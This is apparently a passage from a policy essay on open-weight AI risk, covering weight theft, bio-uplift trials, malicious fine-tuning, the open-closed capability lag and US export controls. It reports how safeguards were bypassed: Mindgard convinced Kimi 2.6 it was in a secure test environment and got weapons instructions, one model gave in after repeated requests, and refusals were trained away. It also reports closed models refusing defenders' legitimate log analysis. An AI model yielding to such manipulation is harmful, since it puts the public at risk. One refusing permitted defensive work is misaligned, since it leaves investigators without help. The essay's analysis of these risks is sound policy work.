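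The defences that protect a large file do little here. If the average answer in those 16 million exchanges was 1,000 tokens long, the answers would total about 70 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B. They would also leave by the same route as every paying customer's answers. RAND's SL3 limits how fast one account can query a model, but a company with 24,000 accounts can stay under the limit on each. The developer has to check who its customers are, look for accounts that behave alike, and perhaps show less of the model's reasoning. All of these measures inconvenience honest customers too.

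Distillation is a poor substitute for theft in some respects. The copy is usually less capable than the original, and the rival needs a capable model of its own to start from. A thief with the weights has the complete model, can study its internal workings and can use it without the developer seeing the queries. Distillation therefore matters most for commercial competition, while a state that wanted the exact model for its own hackers or weapons scientists would still have good reason to steal the weights.

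### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would come from independent teams that tried to steal the weights with a laboratory's permission. RAND already recommends this. At SL3, an elite outside team receives the system's design, its code and an employee's login details, then sees how far it can get. A laboratory could publish who tested it, which models were in scope, what level of attacker the team imitated and whether the team reached the weights, without revealing the team's methods. For SL4 and above, the testers would need experience of state hacking, which few people outside government have. The NSA could run those tests and let the laboratory announce the result.

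Such a test can disprove a claim of security if the team reaches the weights, but a failed attempt shows only that the team could not get in with the time and tools it had. Repeated failures by different skilled teams would be much stronger evidence of security.

Laboratories would also have to disclose their breaches. Since December 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. In 2024 this rule covered Google and Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were privately owned. California's AI safety law of 2025 requires large developers to report certain incidents to the state, but it counts the theft of weights only if somebody dies or is injured as a result, so a theft by a foreign intelligence service would probably not qualify. A better rule would cover every confirmed theft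 of weights and any serious intrusion into research systems, with a confidential report to the government first and a public one later. A rule limited to stolen weights would not have covered the 2023 break-in at OpenAI, because the intruder took only discussions.

Both kinds of evidence bear on the dispute between Aschenbrenner and those who would leave security to the companies. His claim that only the government could protect the weights would look wrong if teams with the skills of a state kept failing to reach them at a privately run laboratory. If those teams kept succeeding, even at laboratories that had implemented RAND's SL4 measures, it would be hard to argue that companies should guard the most dangerous models without government help.

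## How much danger does publishing weights add?

Guarding a model's weights protects the public only if the model is more dangerous than the ones people can already download. For biological weapons, researchers measure the danger by giving some people a model and comparing them with people who have only the internet, a difference they call uplift. For cyberattacks, they can let the model attack practice systems by itself. These tests are cheaper and quicker than experiments on people, so the evidence on cyberattacks is much more up to date than the evidence on biology.

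### The planning studies of early 2024

When NTIA wrote its July 2024 report, two experiments had tested whether language models help people plan biological attacks. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the one RAND ran with models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three people played attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two unnamed models. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

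Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for its biology and for its logistics. RAND multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so a plan with the highest logistics score (9) and the lowest biology score (1) would get 3 rather than the ordinary average of 5. The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52. A gap that small could easily be chance, and with so few teams a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The published statistics are compatible with models improving a plan by as much as 0.8 points. No plan reached the range the experts considered satisfactory.

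The result is hard to apply to open weights because one of the two models refused many detailed questions, and the teams using it went back to searching the web. RAND was therefore partly measuring the developer's safeguards, which the user of an open model can remove. RAND also added a team skilled at getting round refusals, and that team wrote the highest-scoring plan, at 5.24. But Mouton and colleagues found from the chat logs that the team owed its score mainly to careful reading of published research. The experts also scored its plan without the final round of discussion, which lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

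RAND announced that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this may overstate the result of RAND's study, which covered only planning. An attacker would still have to do the laboratory work, and a model might help more or less with that than with planning.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the other, larger experiment. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the average score was 0.88 points higher for biologists with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither difference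 was statistically significant, and the study was too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, so their result is the better guide to an open model. But experts may also have gained more because they knew what to ask. The model might have been more useful with a web browser or other tools, which it lacked. OpenAI also found that step-by-step protocols for quite dangerous pathogens were easier to find online than it had expected. A model adds less danger by repeating information that is already easy to find.

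These studies gave reasonable support to NTIA's view that the models of 2024 added little to what an attacker could learn from the internet. GPT-4 was about as capable as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest open model in July 2024, so a small effect from GPT-4 suggested a small effect from Llama. But neither study included any laboratory work.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without any language models. Nobody taught either group the techniques. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce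 a harmless virus, which together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

Four people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five people without them (6.6 per cent). If two more people in the first group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40 per cent of people with models and 19 per cent of those without to succeed. At the low rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

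Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

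Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got the DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Over the eight weeks, the people using models came to think the models helped them less, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

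The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists in two months. It can't rule out a smaller benefit, and even doubling a small number of capable attackers would matter if each could start an epidemic. On the other hand, the participants had easier work than a real attacker would, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require them to combine the steps into one project.

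### Why stronger models might give a different result

The week before the trial began, OpenAI told Axios that it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "high" risk level for biological weapons in its own safety framework, as Fortune (2025) reported. Participants used o3 and got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August, two weeks before the trial ended. For most of the trial, then, they had only OpenAI models that the company placed below the "high" level. Anthropic had been more cautious about Claude Opus 4, which was also in the trial. It had released that model in May 2025 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

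Models have also kept improving at answering scientific questions. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly its AI Safety Institute, found that models first matched its human experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they later beat the experts by up to 60 per cent and increasingly gave real-time help in the laboratory. But the 2025 trial is a reason not to treat test scores as a measure of danger. The models in that trial already did very well on biology tests, yet few of the novices using them finished the core tasks. One explanation Hong and colleagues suggest is that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

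People with some training might get much more from the same model than beginners would. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than students, though the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. A disaffected graduate student may therefore be a more realistic worry than a complete beginner, but the 2025 trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the techniques.

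According to CBS News, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. This is evidence that some people try this, but it does not show how much Claude helped them. No published trial has repeated the laboratory work with 2026 models, so the best experimental evidence on biology is more than a year behind the technology.

In a 2025 post on its biological safeguards, OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how much protection was enough. OpenAI also signed the industry letter of July 2026, which asked for a much looser standard of "demonstrated harms".

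### How well safeguards survive publication

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cyberattacks, they trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

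OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the "high" level in either field, even though OpenAI had used its own advanced training methods on it. The altered model did worse than o3. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not advance the frontier by much. On most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well.

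This is a much better test than checking whether the model refuses a dangerous request, because it assumes that an attacker will remove the refusals. Of its two comparisons, the one with a fixed danger level is more useful, because the one with other open models gets easier to pass each time somebody publishes a stronger model. OpenAI also judged its own product, and it could test only the methods available in 2025, while attackers can keep improving a published model for years with better tools and training methods.

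Other developers' models have offered little resistance. In UK AISI's tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task but complied after the testers asked again a few times. Kimi K3, the strongest open model when UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested it together, helped with attacks "without pushback", according to The Decoder.

Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, spent a week getting around the safeguards of an earlier model, Kimi 2.6. It altered the model's instructions and persuaded it that it was in a secure test environment. The model then produced instructions for making weapons and wrote prompts for a second assistant with even fewer limits. CBS News does not report that anyone checked whether the weapons instructions would work. People use similar methods on closed models, but Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, can't fix copies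 people have already downloaded.

Removing documents that contain dangerous knowledge from the training data is a more promising safeguard, because someone who trains away the model's refusals then has much less dangerous knowledge to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that this filtering makes open models' safeguards resistant to tampering.

Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking, because a developer can leave out detailed papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant. A model that can find and repair faults in software needs much the same knowledge as one that exploits them. Someone who already has the missing papers could give them to the model, so filtering would do more to stop a beginner than a specialist.

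### The delay between closed and open models

The "policymaking runway" is NTIA's term for the time left to prepare before an open model matches a dangerous closed one. Researchers estimate it from past releases by finding the oldest closed model that matches a new open one and comparing the two release dates.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measured the lag using 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In one simulated network, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. These two comparisons give the institute's estimated lag of four to seven months.

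Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of general ability, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. In October 2026, it separately measured how far open models trailed in cyberattack ability, using Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, and listed the finding on its *Open-weight models* page.

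| Source | Ability | Open models | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general | leading models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general | leading models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, 2025 (internal tests) | cyberattacks | models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cyberattacks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

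The figures do not show a clear trend. UK AISI found the gap in hacking ability narrowing, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the long end of UK AISI's range. Still, all the gaps are far shorter than the 16 months between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. At the present pace, an open model could match a worrying closed one in less time than NTIA's inquiry took.

A delay of months can also mean a large difference in ability when closed models improve suddenly. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If open models took four to seven months to catch up, they would match these two between August and November, but the institute warned that its results could not predict this. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyberattacks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed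 American models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels of a test based on flaws in the Chrome browser.

The simulated networks also had no security staff trying to stop the intruder, so the tests overstate the danger every model would pose to a well-defended company. But UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

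Price also matters to attackers. One long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was by far the weakest on the networks, but on the short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 could both solve every time, it cost about a forty-fifth as much, so a criminal could afford to attack many more targets. The largest open models still need expensive machines, which many users have to rent, so the hosting companies have some chance of noticing abuse. That chance shrinks as smaller models catch up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year.

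### Open models in defence

Hugging Face was able to compare open and closed models in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its staff had to examine a log of more than 17,000 actions to work out what the intruders had done, and they first sent the material to leading closed models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

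The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also kept the stolen passwords in the log inside the company. Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need it.

The case is strong evidence that open models can help defenders, even when they are months behind the best closed ones. Reading a log is easier than planning an attack, so a somewhat weaker model was good enough. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed ones. Closed developers could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance and giving them a less restricted version. That would help a large company more than a small one that had never thought to apply, and the teams would still have to send sensitive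 data outside the company.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, claims that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the AI risk researcher Henry Papadatos calls this overstated. He says a hospital can't change its methods as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can do so in a week. Epoch AI found support for his point in October 2026. Mozilla publishes the code for some Firefox security fixes before users receive the update, and a skilled attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, producing working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla could shorten the wait, but many hospitals and small firms take weeks or months to install an update they have received.

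### NTIA's conclusion under its own test

In July 2024, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. Under its test, a restriction was justified only if an open model added danger beyond that of closed models, other technology and the open models already in circulation.

In 2024 NTIA could not say whether open models added to the risk of cyberattacks, but they now do. The Firefox experiment suggests that an open model can cheaply do work that used to require a specialist, and attackers can get the kind of help from GLM-5.2 that closed models refused to give even to Hugging Face's investigators. But banning the publication of models no better than GLM-5.3 would achieve very little, because anyone can download GLM-5.3, so NTIA's conclusion still holds for models at or below that level. It would probably not hold for an open model as good at hacking as the best closed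 models of 2026, unless its developer could show that defenders had already fixed most of the flaws the model could find.

For biology, the conclusion still stands mainly because nobody has done the experiment that could overturn it. NTIA's statement that no model gave more help than the internet is now doubtful, because the best estimate from the 2025 trial is a modest benefit, with wide uncertainty. But the trial falls far short of the "significant evidence of risk" that NTIA wanted before it would support the heaviest restrictions.

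A larger version of that trial, with four groups of volunteers, would settle the question. One group would have only the internet, and a second would also have a leading closed model with its safeguards on. The third would have the best open model already public and the fourth the new model awaiting release, both with their refusals trained away. If the fourth group did clearly better than all the others, publishing the new model would add danger by NTIA's definition. The government would have to decide beforehand how large a difference was too large, which neither NTIA nor OpenAI managed to do in 2024.

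Such a trial would be expensive. The researchers would need about 320 people in each group, or nearly 1,300 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the 2025 success rate of 6.6 per cent. They could use fewer people if they counted the steps each person completed instead of only the final successes.

The harder problem is finishing a trial in time. Hong and colleagues published their results almost eight months after their volunteers started work, and open models now trail closed ones by about four months in general ability. A trial that began the day a closed model went on sale would probably end after an open model had caught up with it. To be useful, the trial would have to start before the closed model was released, and its developer would have to agree. The White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models would not fill the gap for open models, because,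 according to The Next Web, it reportedly does not yet cover them.

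## Do export controls on models help or hurt the United States against China?

The experiments on marginal risk are mostly about attackers with little money or skill. China has its own laboratories, engineers and power stations, so the value of an export control depends on how much an American model would add to what Chinese companies can already build.

People who favour controls on models argue that open releases can weaken the existing controls on chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China to slow the training of powerful models there. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B and then made the model available to anyone, including Chinese laboratories that could not legally buy the chips. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of its 2024 report, warns that rival states could use open models in military and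 intelligence planning, and that these models could undercut the chip controls.

Rivals could also copy the design. NTIA notes that leading laboratories had already used Llama 2's architecture and training process to build models of similar quality. The Beijing startup 01.AI used Llama's architecture for its Yi model in 2023 but trained its own weights. Meta had described the architecture in a public paper, so 01.AI could have done this even if Meta had kept the weights private.

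Opponents of controls worry that if American companies stop publishing weights, businesses that want an open model will download a Chinese one, build their products on it and probably use its next version too. In June 2024 CNAS (2024) warned that Chinese startups had already begun to "win the open source AI race". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open weights would cede leadership in open models to other countries.

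The same open release can both help and hurt the United States against China. A new Llama model might help the Chinese military and also keep an Indonesian startup from choosing Alibaba's Qwen. Its military value to China depends mainly on how far ahead it is of the best Chinese model.

### Llama and the Chinese army

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built a tool called ChatBIT on one of Meta's models. Reuters found the tool in a June 2024 paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion weights to answer questions on military subjects. They wanted it to process intelligence and help officers make operational decisions, and they hoped later versions would assist with planning and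 training.

The paper contained little evidence that ChatBIT was useful. It claimed that the tool outperformed some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain the measurement or say whether any unit was using the tool. The researchers had fine-tuned ChatBIT on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, called a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of tokens in an ordinary training run. Her comparison was a little unfair, because fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch. 100,000 good examples can change a model's behaviour a great deal, though they cannot make a small, old model as capable as GPT-4.

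Reuters also described a paper by two researchers at AVIC, the state-owned aircraft maker, who had used Llama 2 to work on jamming strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

Meta replied that its terms forbade military use and that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. This was true, but Meta had no realistic way to enforce its terms against the PLA. Meta's better argument was that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was, by Meta's account, investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI.

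The case is also a poor argument for the export controls that officials were considering in 2024. Training a Llama model of that size took at most about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, less than a six-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order. A control set at that threshold would not have stopped ChatBIT's developers from downloading the same file.

By 2025 the PLA had good Chinese models to choose from. In October of that year, Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA procurement notices from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models. The Llama papers show that Chinese military researchers are willing to use American open weights, but not that the weights gave them an ability they would otherwise have lacked.

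### Why export law stops at publication

On 8 May 2024 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was considering export controls on closed models. At the time, an American company could sell its best closed model to almost any foreign customer without asking the government. Officials were thinking of using the threshold in Biden's order to decide which models to cover. The reported plan was at an early stage and did not include open models, which are much harder to control under export law.

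BIS controls exports of commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its regulations generally do not apply to published information or software, and posting a file on a public website without restrictions counts as publishing it.

One reason is that a licence lets the government choose who receives something, but once it is published, anyone can get it. Another is that universities could hardly function if a professor needed a licence to publish a finding or explain it to a foreign student. In 1985 President Reagan made it federal policy to leave the results of unclassified basic research unrestricted as far as possible. The First Amendment also limits what BIS can do, as the government learned when it tried to require a licence for posting encryption programs. Congress has also barred BIS, in most cases, from controlling "informational materials" such as books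 and films.

One of BIS's exceptions to the publication rule covers files that a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool can turn directly into a gun, even when they are on a public website. Supporters of controls could argue that weights are more like those files than like a textbook, because a machine runs them and nobody reads them. The comparison is fair, but a language model has far more uses than a gun file.

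The ENFORCE Act would have settled much of the legal doubt by giving Commerce explicit authority to control exports of AI systems that threatened national security, including open ones. It would also have let the department require Americans to get a licence before helping foreigners develop such systems. Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House in May 2024, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it that month by 43 votes to 3. The full House never voted on it, and it expired at the end of that Congress.

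Open-source developers objected that a licence requirement for exports would work as a ban on publication, since nobody can post a file on the open internet and limit it to Americans. They also feared for projects in which programmers from many countries improve the same model without verifying one another's nationality. The bill's definition of a dangerous system closely followed the one in Biden's order and included models that somebody could foreseeably make dangerous by modifying them. A developer might therefore have needed a licence because of changes other people could make to its model.

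Supporters could reply that the bill did not control any models and only gave Commerce the power to do so later. But a startup deciding in 2024 whether to spend millions on an open model would have had to guess how the department would use that power.

### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued a narrower control as part of its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule covered chips, sorting countries into groups by how many they could buy. It also contained the first export control specifically for model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for many companies based in the United States and close allies.

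BIS exempted published weights because it judged that no open model had yet reached the threshold and that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since controlling it would achieve little if a rival could download something better. Meta or a Chinese developer could therefore have exempted its competitors' closed models by publishing a stronger open one.

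The weights control may not have covered any model on sale when BIS announced it, since Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed the threshold, came out a month later. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS removed the rule, including the control on weights, in a new rule released on 16 November 2026, according to the National Law Review (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes a statement in the new rule that the old one "has never been enforced".

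Removing the licence requirement left a gap, but probably a small one. American laboratories have strong commercial reasons not to sell the weights of their best models to a Chinese competitor. China is more likely to get them by theft, which a licence requirement would not prevent.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to the use of models on their developer's own servers. A letter to Anthropic from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person could have access to its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut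 down both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, known software flaws. It claimed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It admitted that perfect safeguards were probably impossible for any company currently. But it argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, the government would have to stop nearly every new release.

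Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports the administration's claim that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic had not responded seriously. Anthropic later acknowledged that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Amazon's warning is more credible because the company is a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose money from a shutdown, although it also builds its own models.

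S&P Global (2026) reports that in July members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had taken his concerns to the White House. Kessler would not confirm the report, but said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and was based on the department's evaluation of the risks. He named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, had not reviewed the order because the law did not require it.

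The seriousness of the jailbreak remains disputed. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting that the method unlocked the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic described something far more trivial. CAISI could have resolved much of this dispute by publishing a short comparison of what Fable did with the jailbreak and what GPT-5.5 did without one.

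Commerce relied on two legal powers. One allows it to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows it to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about those services. But the firm knew of no precedent for requiring licences for every foreigner because of such a worry.

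The department also had not previously treated the use of hosted software as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a foreign customer who uses a program over the internet, without receiving the program or its underlying technology, has not received an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors did not think BIS already had it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and the case was still pending on 30 June.

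On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but kept the controls on Fable 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. Fable 5 began to return worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had clearance to offer Mythos 5 to American organisations, but would coordinate with the government before expanding access to its foreign partners.

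### Controlling a service and controlling a file

American export law gives the government far more control over a hosted model than over a published file, which cannot be recalled. Anthropic switched off two models on the day it received a letter and switched them on again less than three weeks later. If it had published Fable's weights, an order to stop would have come too late, and the publication rule would probably have put the file outside the department's authority.

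The June order was also very broad. The department was worried about Chinese and Russian intelligence, but the order took the models away from American businesses and from allies who used them to defend their networks. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI. A German company that lost its main model overnight has good reason to keep a copy of one that Washington can't turn off, and many of the best models it could download that summer were Chinese. The fear of losing customers to China is usually an argument against restricting open weights, but it applies to hosted models too.

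R Street Institute's *Model Panic* also raises the question of whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only sends users to other providers. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do the same work, Chinese hackers lost very little from the June restriction. A more useful control would have covered every model with the same ability and given developers time to check who their customers were.

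Once weights are public, the government can still restrict the machines that run them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious candidate, and the rule that abolished the control on weights in November 2026 tightened the controls on computing. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will give a Chinese-owned company more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide.

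A limit of that size would be a real obstacle to training. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 750 chips would take about four years to train a model like Llama 3.1 405B. The limit would do much less to stop a company from running a model that already exists. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fit in the memory of about 35 H100s if stored at one byte each, so a company just under the limit could run perhaps twenty copies.

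The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) finds that chip controls could slow the training of frontier models and still leave China with a lead in manufacturing. Open models reduce the computing power that Chinese factories need to use AI, and the factories then produce data that help China improve its industrial systems. Withholding American weights would not prevent this, because Chinese developers publish strong models themselves.

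### Chinese models in American companies

DeepSeek reached the top rank in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model for which it had trained its own base model, so it did not need American weights. But it made some smaller versions of R1 from Llama, so Meta's openness helped it reach users with cheaper machines. That April, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on China, accused the company of passing Americans' data to China and censoring its answers, and said it had very probably used distillation to copy American models. The committee asked the White House for new restrictions on exporting AI models to China, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). Such restrictions might make distillation harder if they covered hosted models, but they would not stop Americans from downloading DeepSeek's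 models.

Within a day of its release in July 2026, Kimi K3 passed Fable 5 on a closely watched ranking for frontend coding, the programming of the parts of a website that users see. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) calls this a first for a Chinese model. The ranking covers only one kind of programming, so it does not show that Kimi is the better model overall, but many businesses need little more than frontend coding.

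On 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) reported that American companies already used Chinese open models widely and that much of this use was hard to track. They blamed the lack of an American open model that could compete on both price and performance.

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the committees' most striking figure, which comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of the tokens in OpenRouter's American traffic went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that such figures could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because they leave out companies that run models on their own machines. But they also leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic,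 and OpenRouter's customers are people who shop around for models. So although the figure is a good sign of what price-conscious developers choose, it is a poor estimate of China's share of the American market.

Price explains much of the choice. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when used over the internet. Companies also like being able to alter a model. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash had approved several Chinese model families. Airbnb had earlier said that most of its AI work ran on American models and that approved American providers hosted the Chinese ones it used, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Under that arrangement, customers' data need not go to China.

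The committees' evidence on security was weaker. According to Yeni Şafak, they did not establish that the companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak. They warned that the models might have faults that ordinary tests would miss. Uren found this "a bit handwavy" because the warning could apply to any AI system. He is right that it could, although a developer under pressure from Beijing has more reason than most to hide something. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model produces as untrusted, which is sensible whoever made the model.

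The chairmen compared the models to equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, which small American telephone companies bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid them billions of dollars to remove. The comparison exaggerates how hard it is to switch models. A crew has to visit a tower to remove a transmitter, while a company can replace a model by downloading another and changing its software. The company may also have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing, which could take months for a product like Composer.

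The committees published 12 recommendations, none of which had become law at the time. They wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Companies would get a standard "bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. A national initiative would support American open models with public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

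They did not propose banning all American companies from using the models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that such a ban might violate the First Amendment because the models are freely available online. Purchasing rules carry less legal risk and would still influence the many companies that sell to the government.

The committees' findings are strong evidence that Chinese open models are popular but weak evidence that export controls made them so. The United States never enforced a control on publishing weights. American companies published fewer of their best models than Chinese companies did because they expected to earn more by selling access. Abandoning export controls would therefore not win customers back unless an American developer also had a reason to publish a cheap, strong model. The proposed national initiative is at least aimed at that problem.

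### Beijing's draft controls

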